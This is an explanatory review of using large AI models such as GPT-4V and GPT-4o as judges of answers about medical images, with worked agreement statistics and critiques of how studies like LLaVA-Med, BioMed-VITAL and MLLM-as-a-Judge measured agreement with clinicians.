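# Using a strong AI model to judge side-by-side answers about medical images, and how far its verdicts match clinicians'

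## What side-by-side judging is and how agreement is measured

In side-by-side judging, a rater compares two AI models by reading their answers to the same question and saying which is better. In medical imaging, the question comes with a picture, such as an X-ray or a microscope slide, and the natural rater is a clinician. Since 2023, developers have often used a large AI model instead. One early choice was GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, which newer models have since superseded. A model used this way is called a judge model, and the answers it compares are called candidate answers.

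*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the task, using a chest X-ray of a patient with a tracheostomy tube, a breathing tube that enters through the neck. The hospital radiologist reported a hazy patch in the right upper lung and a heart that looked enlarged, perhaps only because of the angle. Two versions of MAIRA-2, a model that writes radiology reports, described the same X-ray. Report A notes a breathing tube in the windpipe, a catheter, low lung volumes and no sign of pneumonia. Report B also lists the breathing tube, along with a feeding tube, an enlarged heart, mild fluid in the lungs and a shadow behind the heart.

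Suppose a judge model gets the film, the request "describe the findings" and the two reports, and must choose the better one. Report B is right about the heart, but it also adds lung fluid and a shadow that the radiologist did not mention. Both reports name the wrong kind of tube and omit the patch in the right upper lung. Samokhin and colleagues call B more clinically accurate, which is reasonable, but a clinician who weighs unsupported findings heavily could prefer A.

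### Why free text needs a judge

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers. For free text, the older automatic method is to count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which the developers take as correct. BLEU and ROUGE are the usual measures of this kind. They handle negations in radiology poorly, because "effusion" and "no effusion" differ by one short word but mean opposite things. They also miss synonyms. *RadSight* (2026) gives the example of "heart enlargement" and "cardiomegaly", which mean the same thing but share no words. *CLEAR* (2025) names the same two weaknesses.

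Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, built a scoring method meant to avoid this weakness. A language model splits each report into single findings and is not allowed to match two findings that contradict each other. They tested it on report text without images, using 599 imaging findings, each with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. To pass a case, a method had to give the faithful rewrite the higher score, and a tie counted as a failure. Theirs passed 597 of the 599 cases.

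Comparing meanings instead of words has limited benefit. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts, so it can recognise many synonyms. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, made deliberate changes to spine MRI reports and measured the effect on the score. Reversing a negation lowered it by 6.6%, and moving a finding to the wrong vertebral level lowered it by 5.3%. A supposedly harmless paraphrase also lowered it by 6.6%, and superficial changes of structure lowered it by 11.5%, more than either error. The paraphrase figure, unlike the structure figure, deserves some caution because one of the swaps was "disc protrusion" for "disc bulge", which radiologists distinguish.

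*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test on chest X-ray reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on the right order of the candidate reports in 30 difficult cases. BLEU matched that order in 4 cases, ROUGE-L in 2 and BERTScore in 6. None of them matched it in any of the three cases about a wrong location. A scoring method built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched it in all 30, although the same team designed both the method and the test.

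Clinicians can judge the answers, but their time is expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from work on text. Physicians took about ten minutes to rate one AI-written summary of a patient's record, while a judge model took 22 seconds. In another project, clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements, or about seven minutes per statement. A developer who wants to compare every pair of five models on 1,000 images needs 10,000 comparisons. At two minutes each, these would take a radiologist more than 300 hours, and the developer will want to repeat them after the next round of training.

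### Three formats for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described this format for general chat models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noted a practical drawback, that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so five models make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. A more serious limit for medicine is that the verdict is only relative, so a report that misses a collapsed lung can still win if the other report misses it too. The verdict can also shift with the order of the answers (position bias) or favour the longer answer regardless of content (verbosity bias).

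In pointwise scoring, the rater scores one answer on a scale without comparing it with a rival. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three thoracic radiologists scored reports by five models and by other radiologists without knowing who had written each one. They rated clarity, for example, from 1 to 5. This format works well for comparing many models, because each new model needs only its own scores. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between answers and are likely to change if the judge model changes. A judge model can also use the scale differently from experts. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026), Pakull, Warmer and colleagues tested open-weight judge models on German hospital documents, without images. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b,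 rated the concision of report summaries 1.31 points higher than the experts did on a five-point scale.

In a pass-or-fail check, the rater says whether a defined fault, such as a clinical error, is present. The rater can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and a judge can reduce its misses by raising more false alarms. Pakull and colleagues asked judges to find serious errors in letters to cancer patients. Depending on the configuration, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of the faulty sections. The configuration that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists because it raised so many false alarms.

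Developers sometimes convert judgments from one format to another, and a published agreement figure may not show that they did. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (2026), which concerns answers with both images and text, two radiologists made pairwise choices in 50 simulated cases, while the judge model gave scores that the researchers combined and converted into preferences. The comparison therefore tests how well combined scores predict the radiologists' choices, not how well the model chooses when it sees both answers.

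### Image, description or reference answer

The evidence given to a judge of medical answers can vary considerably. In *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives the image, the question and the two candidate answers. In principle, it can detect when a fluent answer describes something absent from the image, but only if it actually uses the image.

The developer can also replace the image with a text description, such as the caption from a journal article. The 2023 LLaVA-Med paper did this when it used a text-only GPT-4 to judge its medical chat model. The judge then has to work out the right answer from the description and cannot check any detail that the description leaves out.

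A reference answer makes the task even easier, because it states what a good answer should contain. The GPT-5.2 judge of Baharoon and colleagues gets the radiologist's report, the patient's age and the reason for the examination, but no image, so it only compares texts. Similarly, according to *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), human raters did not need to be radiologists or pathologists, because they mainly compared outputs with existing reports and captions. A reference can help a lot. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of text-only answers to mathematics questions. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

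References also have faults. A hospital report may mention an earlier scan or the patient's history, which no model could know from one image, so the 2026 benchmark used GPT-4o to remove such phrases first. A report may also omit a harmless but plainly visible finding, which makes a candidate answer that mentions it look wrong. A judge that agrees with clinicians when given a reference has shown that it can compare two texts, but it may still be poor at reading an X-ray.

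### Counting wins

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred. The win difference is the model's wins minus its losses, divided by all its comparisons. Either can be calculated from the other when there are no ties, but when there are many, the two can give very different impressions of a model.

In a study by Samokhin and colleagues, a radiologist with 15 years of experience compared chest X-ray reports written by one model before and after extra training, using 100 images. The newer version won 33 comparisons, lost 7 and tied 60, so its win rate was 33% and its win difference was 26 percentage points. Without the ties, its win rate was 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. All three numbers are correct, but a reader who saw only the last would not know that the radiologist had no preference in most cases.

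Judges and clinicians may also use ties differently. Pakull and colleagues compared discharge summaries written by doctors with summaries written by a model, again in German and without images. The experts preferred the doctors' text in 84.6% of comparisons, preferred the model's in 7.4% and declared a tie in 8.0%. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, never declared a tie, preferring the doctors' text in 66.3% of comparisons and the model's in 33.7%. Both favored the doctors' text overall, but the experts did so by about 77 percentage points and the judge by about 33.

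Zheng and colleagues ran the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Under that rule, a recorded tie can mean either that the judge rated the answers equal or that it gave inconsistent verdicts.

### Measuring agreement

Two raters can produce similar win rates while disagreeing about many individual pairs, so measuring agreement requires comparing their verdicts pair by pair. Suppose a clinician and a judge model each compare the same 100 pairs of answers from models A and B, with no ties allowed.

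| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician prefers A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Clinician prefers B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the two give the same verdict, here 50 + 20 out of 100, or 70%. Some of that would arise by luck. If each rater kept the same overall preference for A but assigned verdicts at random, both would say A in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of pairs and both would say B in 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%. Chance agreement is therefore 54%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

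kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Ding and colleagues report only raw agreement. Their best judge on medical images, OpenAI's o1, matched the choices of three general practitioners in 68.9% of cases. The preferred answer was in position A 51.3% of the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% however often the judge chose A. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.38.

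A common scale, due to Landis and Koch, labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are only conventions. Agreement among clinicians on the same items is usually a more informative reference point, but it varies a lot. For the discharge summaries of Pakull and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement among the experts was 0.93 on the criterion "human-written" and only 0.51 on "complete". Estimates of kappa are also less precise when the sample is small. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.35 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.54. With 30 items, the number used to check the human raters in the 2026 preference-optimization benchmark, the interval around the same kappa would run from about zero to 0.70.

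Other data call for other statistics:

- Weighted kappa is for ordered scales. It counts a large disagreement, such as 1 against 5, as worse than a small one, such as 4 against 5; with quadratic weights, a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.
- Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. With two categories, chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of verdicts that the two raters give to one category. In the worked example q is 0.65 and AC1 is about 0.45, so the same 100 verdicts move from "fair" to "moderate".
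- The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. Genovese and colleagues cite a value of 0.818 between clinicians and an OpenAI o3-mini judge on summaries of patient records.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It takes the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by all pairs. If two rankings of four models differ only in one neighbouring swap, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

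When almost all ratings fall in one category, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement, and a few ratings can change it a lot. This is normal in error checking, since most answers contain no serious error. In a pass-or-fail check of 100 answers, for example, the clinician might flag five and the judge five different ones, with both passing the other 90. Raw agreement would be 90%, but chance agreement would be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so kappa would be −0.05. If three of the five flags coincided, raw agreement would rise only to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58.

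Real data show the same effect. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three experts labelled 1,080 text answers to patients' questions. At least two of the three agreed on 95.8% of the answers, but chance-corrected agreement was modest because the severe categories were so rare. This is why Pakull and colleagues use Gwet's coefficients instead of kappa. In the invented example above, Gwet's AC1 is 0.89.

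AC1 can also mislead. The value of 0.89 in the example counts as "almost perfect" agreement, even though the judge found none of the clinician's five errors. Kappa is arguably the fairer measure here, since the judge's flags gave no useful information about the clinician's. For error checks, the more useful measure is recall, the share of the clinician's errors that the judge also flags, together with the number of false alarms. Pakull and colleagues use recall as their main measure for this format.

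People who work with agreement figures hold three views on using a judge model for clinical content. Some think it can replace clinicians once it agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another. Others think it cannot, because the verdicts it gets wrong may be the ones on which a patient's safety depends. A third group thinks developers may use a judge, but only for the kinds of image, question and criterion on which someone has already checked it against clinicians.

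## How GPT-4 and GPT-4V came to grade answers about images

The first systematic comparison between a model judge and human raters used text-only chat on nonmedical topics. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, coding and the humanities, and collected answers from six chat models. GPT-4 and human raters compared the answers in pairs. When neither judge declared a tie, GPT-4 and a human chose the same answer 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time.

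The human judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues call them expert-level because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. The researchers asked the judges which answer was more helpful, relevant and accurate. They acknowledge that the study largely neglects safety.

The 85% also covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes on the first part of each question, because the researchers set aside ties, including GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts. With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63%. On the second part of each question, humans agreed with each other slightly more often than GPT-4 agreed with them, 67% against 66%. If chance alone gives 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, kappa for GPT-4 and a human falls from 0.70 to about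 0.49 when ties are included.

GPT-4's lead over human raters is partly a result of how the researchers counted agreement. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that chooses A agrees with two of the three people (67%). A judge that always sides with the majority will therefore score higher than the average pair of humans, even if its judgment is no better than any of theirs. Zheng and colleagues point this out in an appendix and give a better comparison, the agreement between single raters and the majority vote. That was 90% on the first part of the questions, and GPT-4 was five points lower.

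Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of the same medical model would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

### LLaVA-Med and grading from captions

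Model judges reached medical images in the same month. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LLaVA-Med*, described a Microsoft model that answers questions about medical images. They built it by giving extra training to LLaVA, an open general-purpose model that accepts images, and they wanted to know whether the extra training helped in open conversation. GPT-4V was not yet publicly available, so they used the text-only GPT-4 as the judge. Their procedure had six steps:

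1. The team randomly picked 50 images with their captions from a collection of 15 million figures in biomedical articles. LLaVA-Med had not seen these images in training.
2. GPT-4 wrote 143 conversational questions from the text that accompanied the images. The team added 50 requests for a detailed description, taken from a fixed list, which made 193 questions in all. They covered chest X-rays, CT, MRI, tissue slides and gross pathology (photographs of organs and specimens).
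3. GPT-4 read each question, the caption and the sentences in the article that mentioned the figure. It then wrote a reference answer.
4. The candidate model looked at the image and answered the same question.
5. GPT-4 read both answers together with the question, the caption and the article's sentences. It gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained its scores.
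6. The team divided the candidate's score by the reference answer's score to get a relative score.

The best version of LLaVA-Med had a relative score of 50.2%, against 36.1% for the original LLaVA. Its answers earned about half as many points as GPT-4's own, typically about 4 points if GPT-4's answer got 8. The score doesn't measure how many answers were correct or how many comparisons LLaVA-Med won. The scale starts at 1, so even a worthless answer gets at least 10%. LLaVA-Med did better on conversational questions, at 55.1%, than on detailed descriptions, at 36.4%.

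GPT-4 and LLaVA-Med did not have the same task. One example in the paper is a chest X-ray whose caption mentions the second day of admission, a breathing tube marked with a yellow line and "rapidly worsening" cloudy areas in the lungs. GPT-4's reference answer repeated all of this, although a single X-ray cannot show the day or the worsening. LLaVA-Med described patchy areas in both lungs and said the devices might include breathing tubes, central venous catheters or pulmonary artery catheters. The caption mentions no catheters, so the judge could not check whether they were present.

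GPT-4 wrote most of the questions in this test, all the reference answers and all the scores. It also wrote the conversations used to train LLaVA-Med, so LLaVA-Med may have gained part of its lead over LLaVA by learning to write about medical images as GPT-4 does. That may not explain the whole gap, because LLaVA-Med also did better than LLaVA on three sets of questions with fixed answers, where no judge was involved.

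Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing GPT-4 with models that had to read the image was unfair, but they still call GPT-4 "a consistent and reliable evaluation tool". They report no evidence for either adjective, since no clinician scored the answers for comparison and the paper gives no results from repeated runs. The 50.2% may still reflect a real improvement over LLaVA, but the study cannot show whether a radiologist or pathologist would have seen one.

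### GPT-4V takes over in BioMed-VITAL

OpenAI released GPT-4V in late September 2023, according to *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*. A model acting as judge could now receive the image itself, although GPT-4V often read medical images badly. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, for instance, adding the images to the exam questions did not improve its accuracy.

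In *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment*, Cui, Mao and colleagues (2024) built BioMed-VITAL, a medical image model meant to reflect what clinicians want from an answer. They used GPT-4V to rate possible training data and later to judge the finished model. To support using a model to rate the data, they cited the chat study by Zheng and colleagues.

For the first job, the team began with a small number of choices made by clinicians. The clinicians saw a question about an image with two answers written by GPT-4V, and they chose the better one, accepted both if they were equally good, or rejected both. Such choices are expensive, so the team also had GPT-4V score questions and answers from 0 to 10, using criteria that clinicians had helped write. The criteria covered problems such as missing information, recognition errors and a lack of medical precision.

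The team then trained a small model on both kinds of data to pick out good training examples. GPT-4V had given 400 ratings for every clinician's choice, so the team tried giving the clinicians' choices different weights. On a test set labelled by clinicians, the small model was most accurate when each clinician's choice counted as much as 400 GPT-4V ratings, which gave the two sources about equal influence. Its accuracy was 66.7% with that weighting, compared with 61.6% when each choice counted the same as a single rating.

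Cui and colleagues also compared the small model's ratings and GPT-4V's ratings with the clinicians' preferences. The small model's matched better, although it is much smaller than GPT-4V and was trained partly on GPT-4V's ratings. This is one of the few early direct checks of GPT-4V against clinicians on medical images. The result deserves some caution because the team picked the weight by looking at results on clinician-labelled test data, which favours the small model if the same data served for the comparison. Accuracy also rose and fell with the weight, dropping to 56.3% at a weight of 600, so some of the peak at 400 may be noise.

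Despite this result, the team used GPT-4V to judge the finished model on LLaVA-Med's 50 images and 193 questions. GPT-4V scored each answer against a generated reference answer, and the team again reported relative scores. BioMed-VITAL scored 68.6 and LLaVA-Med 57.9. The paper's abstract reports this difference as an 18.5% improvement.

One version of BioMed-VITAL scored 101.88 on the 34 questions about gross pathology. The score can exceed 100 because it is the candidate's average rating as a percentage of the reference's, not a percentage of correct answers. If the reference answers averaged 8 points and the candidate answers averaged 8.15, the score would be about 102. Li and colleagues had described the reference answer as an upper bound, but the calculation allows a judge to rate the candidate higher. The model may have described organs and specimens better than the reference did, or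 GPT-4V may have rated it higher for its writing style. No clinician compared those answers, so the score fits both explanations equally well.

The scores for LLaVA-Med itself show how little such numbers carry over from one paper to another. Both papers tested it on the same 193 questions:

| Type of image | Relative score with text-only GPT-4 as judge (Li and colleagues) | Relative score with GPT-4V as judge (Cui and colleagues) |
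|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 56.2 | 44.0 |
| MRI | 40.4 | 51.2 |
| CT | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Tissue slides | 52.7 | 60.0 |
| Gross pathology | 51.8 | 86.5 |
| All | 50.2 | 57.9 |

Chest X-rays were LLaVA-Med's best category in the first paper and its worst in the second. The judge and the reference answers both changed, and Cui and colleagues may have used a larger version of the model, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the judge.

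### The 81.73% win rate

Cui and colleagues also report a win rate of "up to 81.73%" against LLaVA-Med on a different test. Its questions came from three existing radiology and pathology collections, VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. The collections include an answer to each question, and many of these answers are only a word or a short phrase.

GPT-4V received the image, the question, this reference answer and the two models' answers. It had to choose answer A, answer B or a tie, and the prompt allowed a tie only as "a last resort". The prompt also contained conflicting instructions to explain the comparison before giving the verdict and to begin the output with the verdict. If GPT-4V began with the verdict, the explanation could not have helped it decide.

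The paper does not give the formula behind the 81.73%. If the team left ties out, BioMed-VITAL may have won fewer than half of its comparisons. Discouraging ties makes that less likely, but it also forces a choice between answers that a clinician might consider equal. The paper does not report whether the team repeated the comparisons with the order of the answers swapped.

The words "up to" also matter because they mark the highest of several results. None of the win rates comes with a check by clinicians. GPT-4V had the reference answer, so the result is more believable as a measure of which model came closer to that answer than as evidence that GPT-4V can judge a medical image.

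### Verdicts as training data

When verdicts are used as training data, a mistaken one can change the model itself, not just mislead readers as it would in a published comparison. In *Self-Training Large Language and Vision Assistant for Medical Question-Answering*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also accepts images, to supply verdicts for training. Their model, STLLaVA-Med, wrote its own questions about 10,000 medical images and two answers to each. The team set it to vary its wording a lot so that the answers would differ.

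GPT-4o then received the image, the question and both answers, but no caption or reference answer. Its instructions were to rate the "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details" of each answer, the same four criteria Li and colleagues had used, and to give each an overall score from 1 to 10. The first line of its output had to contain only the two scores. The higher-scoring answer became the "win" answer and the other the "loss" answer.

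The model then trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(win) / p₀(win)) − log(p(loss) / p₀(loss)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer during training, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the model moves probability towards the winning answer and away from the losing one.

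This formula uses only the order of GPT-4o's scores, not the scores themselves. A pair scored 8 and 7 therefore counts the same as a pair scored 9 and 2, even though the first verdict might easily have gone the other way. If GPT-4o consistently gives higher scores for something that clinicians do not value, the training will teach the model to produce more of it.

This training seems to have made the model's answers more detailed. When asked what was abnormal about a spleen on a CT scan, the model correctly named dark lesions both before and after the DPO stage. Afterwards it also explained why such lesions look dark and listed some general causes. The longer answer may help a student, but it adds no new finding. On open questions from SLAKE, the share of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer rose from 40.1% to 46.7%. A score that also penalises unnecessary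 words barely moved, from 11.0 to 11.5. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 55.5% to 57.7%, which suggests a small improvement beyond length.

Sun and colleagues call GPT-4o a "simulated expert", partly because it did best among the models they tested. It answered 64.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly on VQA-RAD, 71.6% on SLAKE and 76.0% on PathVQA, where random guessing would get about half right. Judging two answers is a different task from answering a question, but these scores are not evidence of specialist knowledge. The researchers warn that GPT-4o may introduce bias when it labels the pairs, and suggest having a second model or a medical expert supervise the labelling.

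### Testing GPT-4V on ordinary images

None of these medical projects measured how often GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts matched people's choices. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did, but none of the 14 datasets it drew on was medical. They included photographs, charts, infographics, mathematics problems, web pages and AI-generated pictures.

The team collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs and about 17,000 answers from six models, including GPT-4V. They tested 11 models as judges in three formats: scoring single answers from 1 to 5 (pointwise), comparing two answers with ties allowed (pairwise), and ranking several answers without ties (batch). Six of the paper's authors independently provided the human judgments, with instructions to ignore the answers' length and position.

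GPT-4V was the best judge overall. In pairwise comparisons, it agreed with the humans in 77.3% of cases when ties were excluded and 63.6% when they were included. With ties excluded, the next best judge, LLaVA-1.6-34b, reached 64.8%, and Google's Gemini reached 61.5%. GPT-4V declared ties about as often as the humans did, but its agreement fell by almost 14 points when ties were included, which suggests that it often declared them on different pairs.

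Accuracy also varied widely across the 14 datasets. Without ties, it ranged from 92.2% on AI-generated pictures to 64.7% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that require knowledge and reasoning. With ties, accuracy on ScienceQA was 41.5%. Although these questions aren't medical, the low scores are a reason not to assume that the 77.3% average would hold for a specialised subject.

GPT-4V did worse in the other two formats. Its scores correlated at 0.490 with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. For batch ranking, Chen and colleagues wrote each order as a string of letters and counted the changes needed to turn the judge's string into the human one, as a share of its length. GPT-4V averaged 0.361, where 0 is a perfect match. With four answers, swapping two neighbours already gives 0.5, and a random order averages about 0.66. GPT-4V's rankings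 were therefore much closer to the human ones than random orders would be, but they often differed.

The researchers also ran GPT-4V six times on the same items. They called a result consistent if more than half of the six verdicts were identical:

| Format | Match with human judgments | Consistent over six runs | Verdicts that humans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 77.3% without ties, 63.6% with ties | 67.5% | 79.3% |
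| Score from 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.490 | 61.1% | 69.9% |
| Batch ranking | Distance of 0.361 (lower is better) | 41.8% | 62.1% |

By this standard, GPT-4V gave no stable verdict on almost a third of the pairs. The team used a setting that makes a model's output fairly random, so a less random setting would probably give steadier results. Those results would not necessarily be more accurate, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

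### Matching a choice and accepting a verdict

The first column of the table shows how often GPT-4V made the same choices that humans had made on their own. For the last column, humans read GPT-4V's verdict and its reasoning, then said whether they agreed. Three annotators reviewed each verdict, and the researchers recorded the consensus.

The 77.3% and 79.3% figures are not comparable, because the first leaves out ties and covers all 14 datasets, while the second covers ten of them. On those ten, with ties included, GPT-4V's verdicts matched the humans' own choices 68.3% of the time. Humans accepted 79.3% of the verdicts, 11 percentage points more than matched their own choices.

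This is unsurprising, because two answers are often close enough for either choice to be defensible. A written explanation may also persuade the reader. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar with text when they showed raters a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted the rater's own. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. That may be good enough for choosing between two travel blogs, but in a medical comparison, a clinician who reads a fluent justification first could overlook an error they would have caught on their own. Agreement figures from raters who saw the model's explanation should therefore be kept separate from those of raters who judged independently.

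Chen and colleagues do not report how often two of their annotators independently chose the same answer, so, unlike in the chat study, there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 77.3%. All six annotators also belonged to the team that designed the test, which makes the human standard less certain.

### Biases and the missing image

The same study found that GPT-4V slightly favoured its own answers and gave longer answers higher scores. When the researchers had GPT-4 expand some answers without changing their meaning, the scores GPT-4V gave rose by an average of 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and Gemini's rose by 0.75, even though the standard prompt told judges to ignore length. Weaker judges were more prone to position bias. When an example in the ranking prompt showed the order ABCD, LLaVA repeated that order in 88.2% of its responses.

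Chen and colleagues had GPT-4V work through three reasoning steps about the image and the instruction before judging. It invented fewer details in its analysis, but its verdicts got worse. Its accuracy on pairs without ties fell from 80.6% to 72.8% on the ten datasets, and the correlation of its scores with human scores fell from 0.557 to 0.299. They suggest that an early misreading of the image could carry over into the verdict. If they are right, longer reasoning would be a risky fix for medical images, where misreadings are common.

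They also tested judges without the image, using about a tenth of the data. In one version the judge saw only the instruction and the answers. In the other it also had a detailed written description of the image. GPT-4V's results were as follows:

| Evidence given to GPT-4V | Pairs without ties | Pairs with ties | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image and no description | 86.8% | 49.1% | 0.299 |
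| Written description | 87.8% | 54.4% | 0.435 |

Both results without ties are higher than the 77.3% GPT-4V achieved with the image. The smaller sample may have contained easier pairs, so these results don't establish that the image made GPT-4V a worse judge. GPT-4V also returned verdicts on only 355 of the 425 pairs when it had neither image nor description, and the other 70 may have been harder.

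Between the two rows, the description added one percentage point when ties were not allowed, so the answers must have contained much of what GPT-4V needed to predict the human choice. Perhaps the worse answer was vague, contradictory or off the subject. The description helped more when ties were allowed and when GPT-4V had to give a score. For three text-only judges, LLaMA-2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, a description lowered the correlation with human scores, so Chen and colleagues' claim that descriptions improve judging is too broad.

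In medical comparisons, a judge can therefore reach high agreement with people on which answer is better while making little or no use of the image. But two radiology reports may be equally fluent and differ only in whether they place a lung nodule on the left or the right, in which case the text alone doesn't show which is correct. A test set needs enough pairs of this kind for its agreement figure to be good evidence of how well the judge reads images.

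### Clinicians beside the judge

Some later work reports clinicians' votes alongside a judge's scores. *TC3-VLM* describes a model for treating combat casualties. A judge model scored its answers on five criteria before and after extra training. For the main version, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, the completeness score rose from 3.77 to 4.53 and the medical accuracy score from 4.01 to 4.49.

Two clinicians also compared answers from before and after training on 40 randomly chosen questions, with the order randomised and ties allowed. One preferred the trained model's answer in 52% of cases and the other in 78%. Both results favour the trained model, as the judge's scores did, but the clinicians differed by 26 percentage points. They compared answers from a version built on Qwen2-VL-7B rather than the main version, which received the judge's highest scores. The researchers avoided the main version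 because its answers before training were so wordy that the clinicians might have recognised them.

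## The case that a model can stand in for clinicians

The two clinicians who voted in the TC3-VLM test differed by 26 percentage points, so a developer who had hired only one of them could have published a very different result. People who would let a judge model replace clinicians base their argument on cases like this. They agree that clinicians set the standard, but argue that one clinician's verdicts are an imprecise measure of it, and that developers already accept verdicts from one or two. If a judge agrees with clinicians as closely as another clinician would, a developer loses no accuracy by using the judge instead. The judge is also much cheaper and gives almost the same verdicts when asked again.

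Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) make most of this argument in *MedHELM*. They assembled 35 medical tests for language models and used a jury of three models to score the free-text answers. The jury agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another, and the researchers concluded that it was valid "as a stand-in for clinician raters".

Clinicians disagree even on questions that sound factual. Genovese and colleagues describe a project in which three clinicians checked whether a patient's record supported the statements in hospital summaries. They agreed on 88.5% of single claims from AI-written text, but on only 66.6% of whole sentences written by doctors. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians applied the same written criteria to the same answers. Their agreement was poor in about 6% of cases for some models' answers and in about 28% for others'.

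Judge models usually reach the same verdict when they grade the same material again. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) ran each of four judges five times on the same conversations, and chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade the same answers twice against identical criteria, and 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

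### Tests against a panel of physicians

One of the highest agreement figures comes from a narrow task. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, collected 1,285 exchanges between 112 surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic chatbot that answers questions before and after procedures. Two physicians from a pool of three independently sorted each exchange into one of four classes, based on whether the message was within the chatbot's scope and whether the chatbot handled it properly, and settled disagreements by discussion. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the physicians' final class in 1,196 exchanges (93.1% agreement, kappa 0.852).

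The physicians and the judge also accepted similar shares of the chatbot's responses, 72.2% and 71.1%. But the judge accepted 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians had rejected, about one in ten, and rejected 50 that they had accepted. It rejected half of those 50 as incomplete or not specific enough. The chatbot and the judge ran on the same Gemini model, so they may share blind spots, as Collaco and colleagues acknowledge. Although the close overall results support the case for a stand-in, the researchers recommend the judge as an aid to physicians and reject replacing them.

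*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a model could replace physician raters. Seven physicians had rated AI-written summaries of real patient records on nine attributes, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organization. OpenAI's o3-mini received the same records and rating scales, plus five worked examples, and rated 40 of the summaries seven times each, at about 5 cents per rating. The intraclass correlation between the physicians' median scores and o3-mini's was 0.818, with a 95% interval from 0.772 to 0.854. When o3-mini replaced each physician in turn, the panel's reliability did not change significantly.

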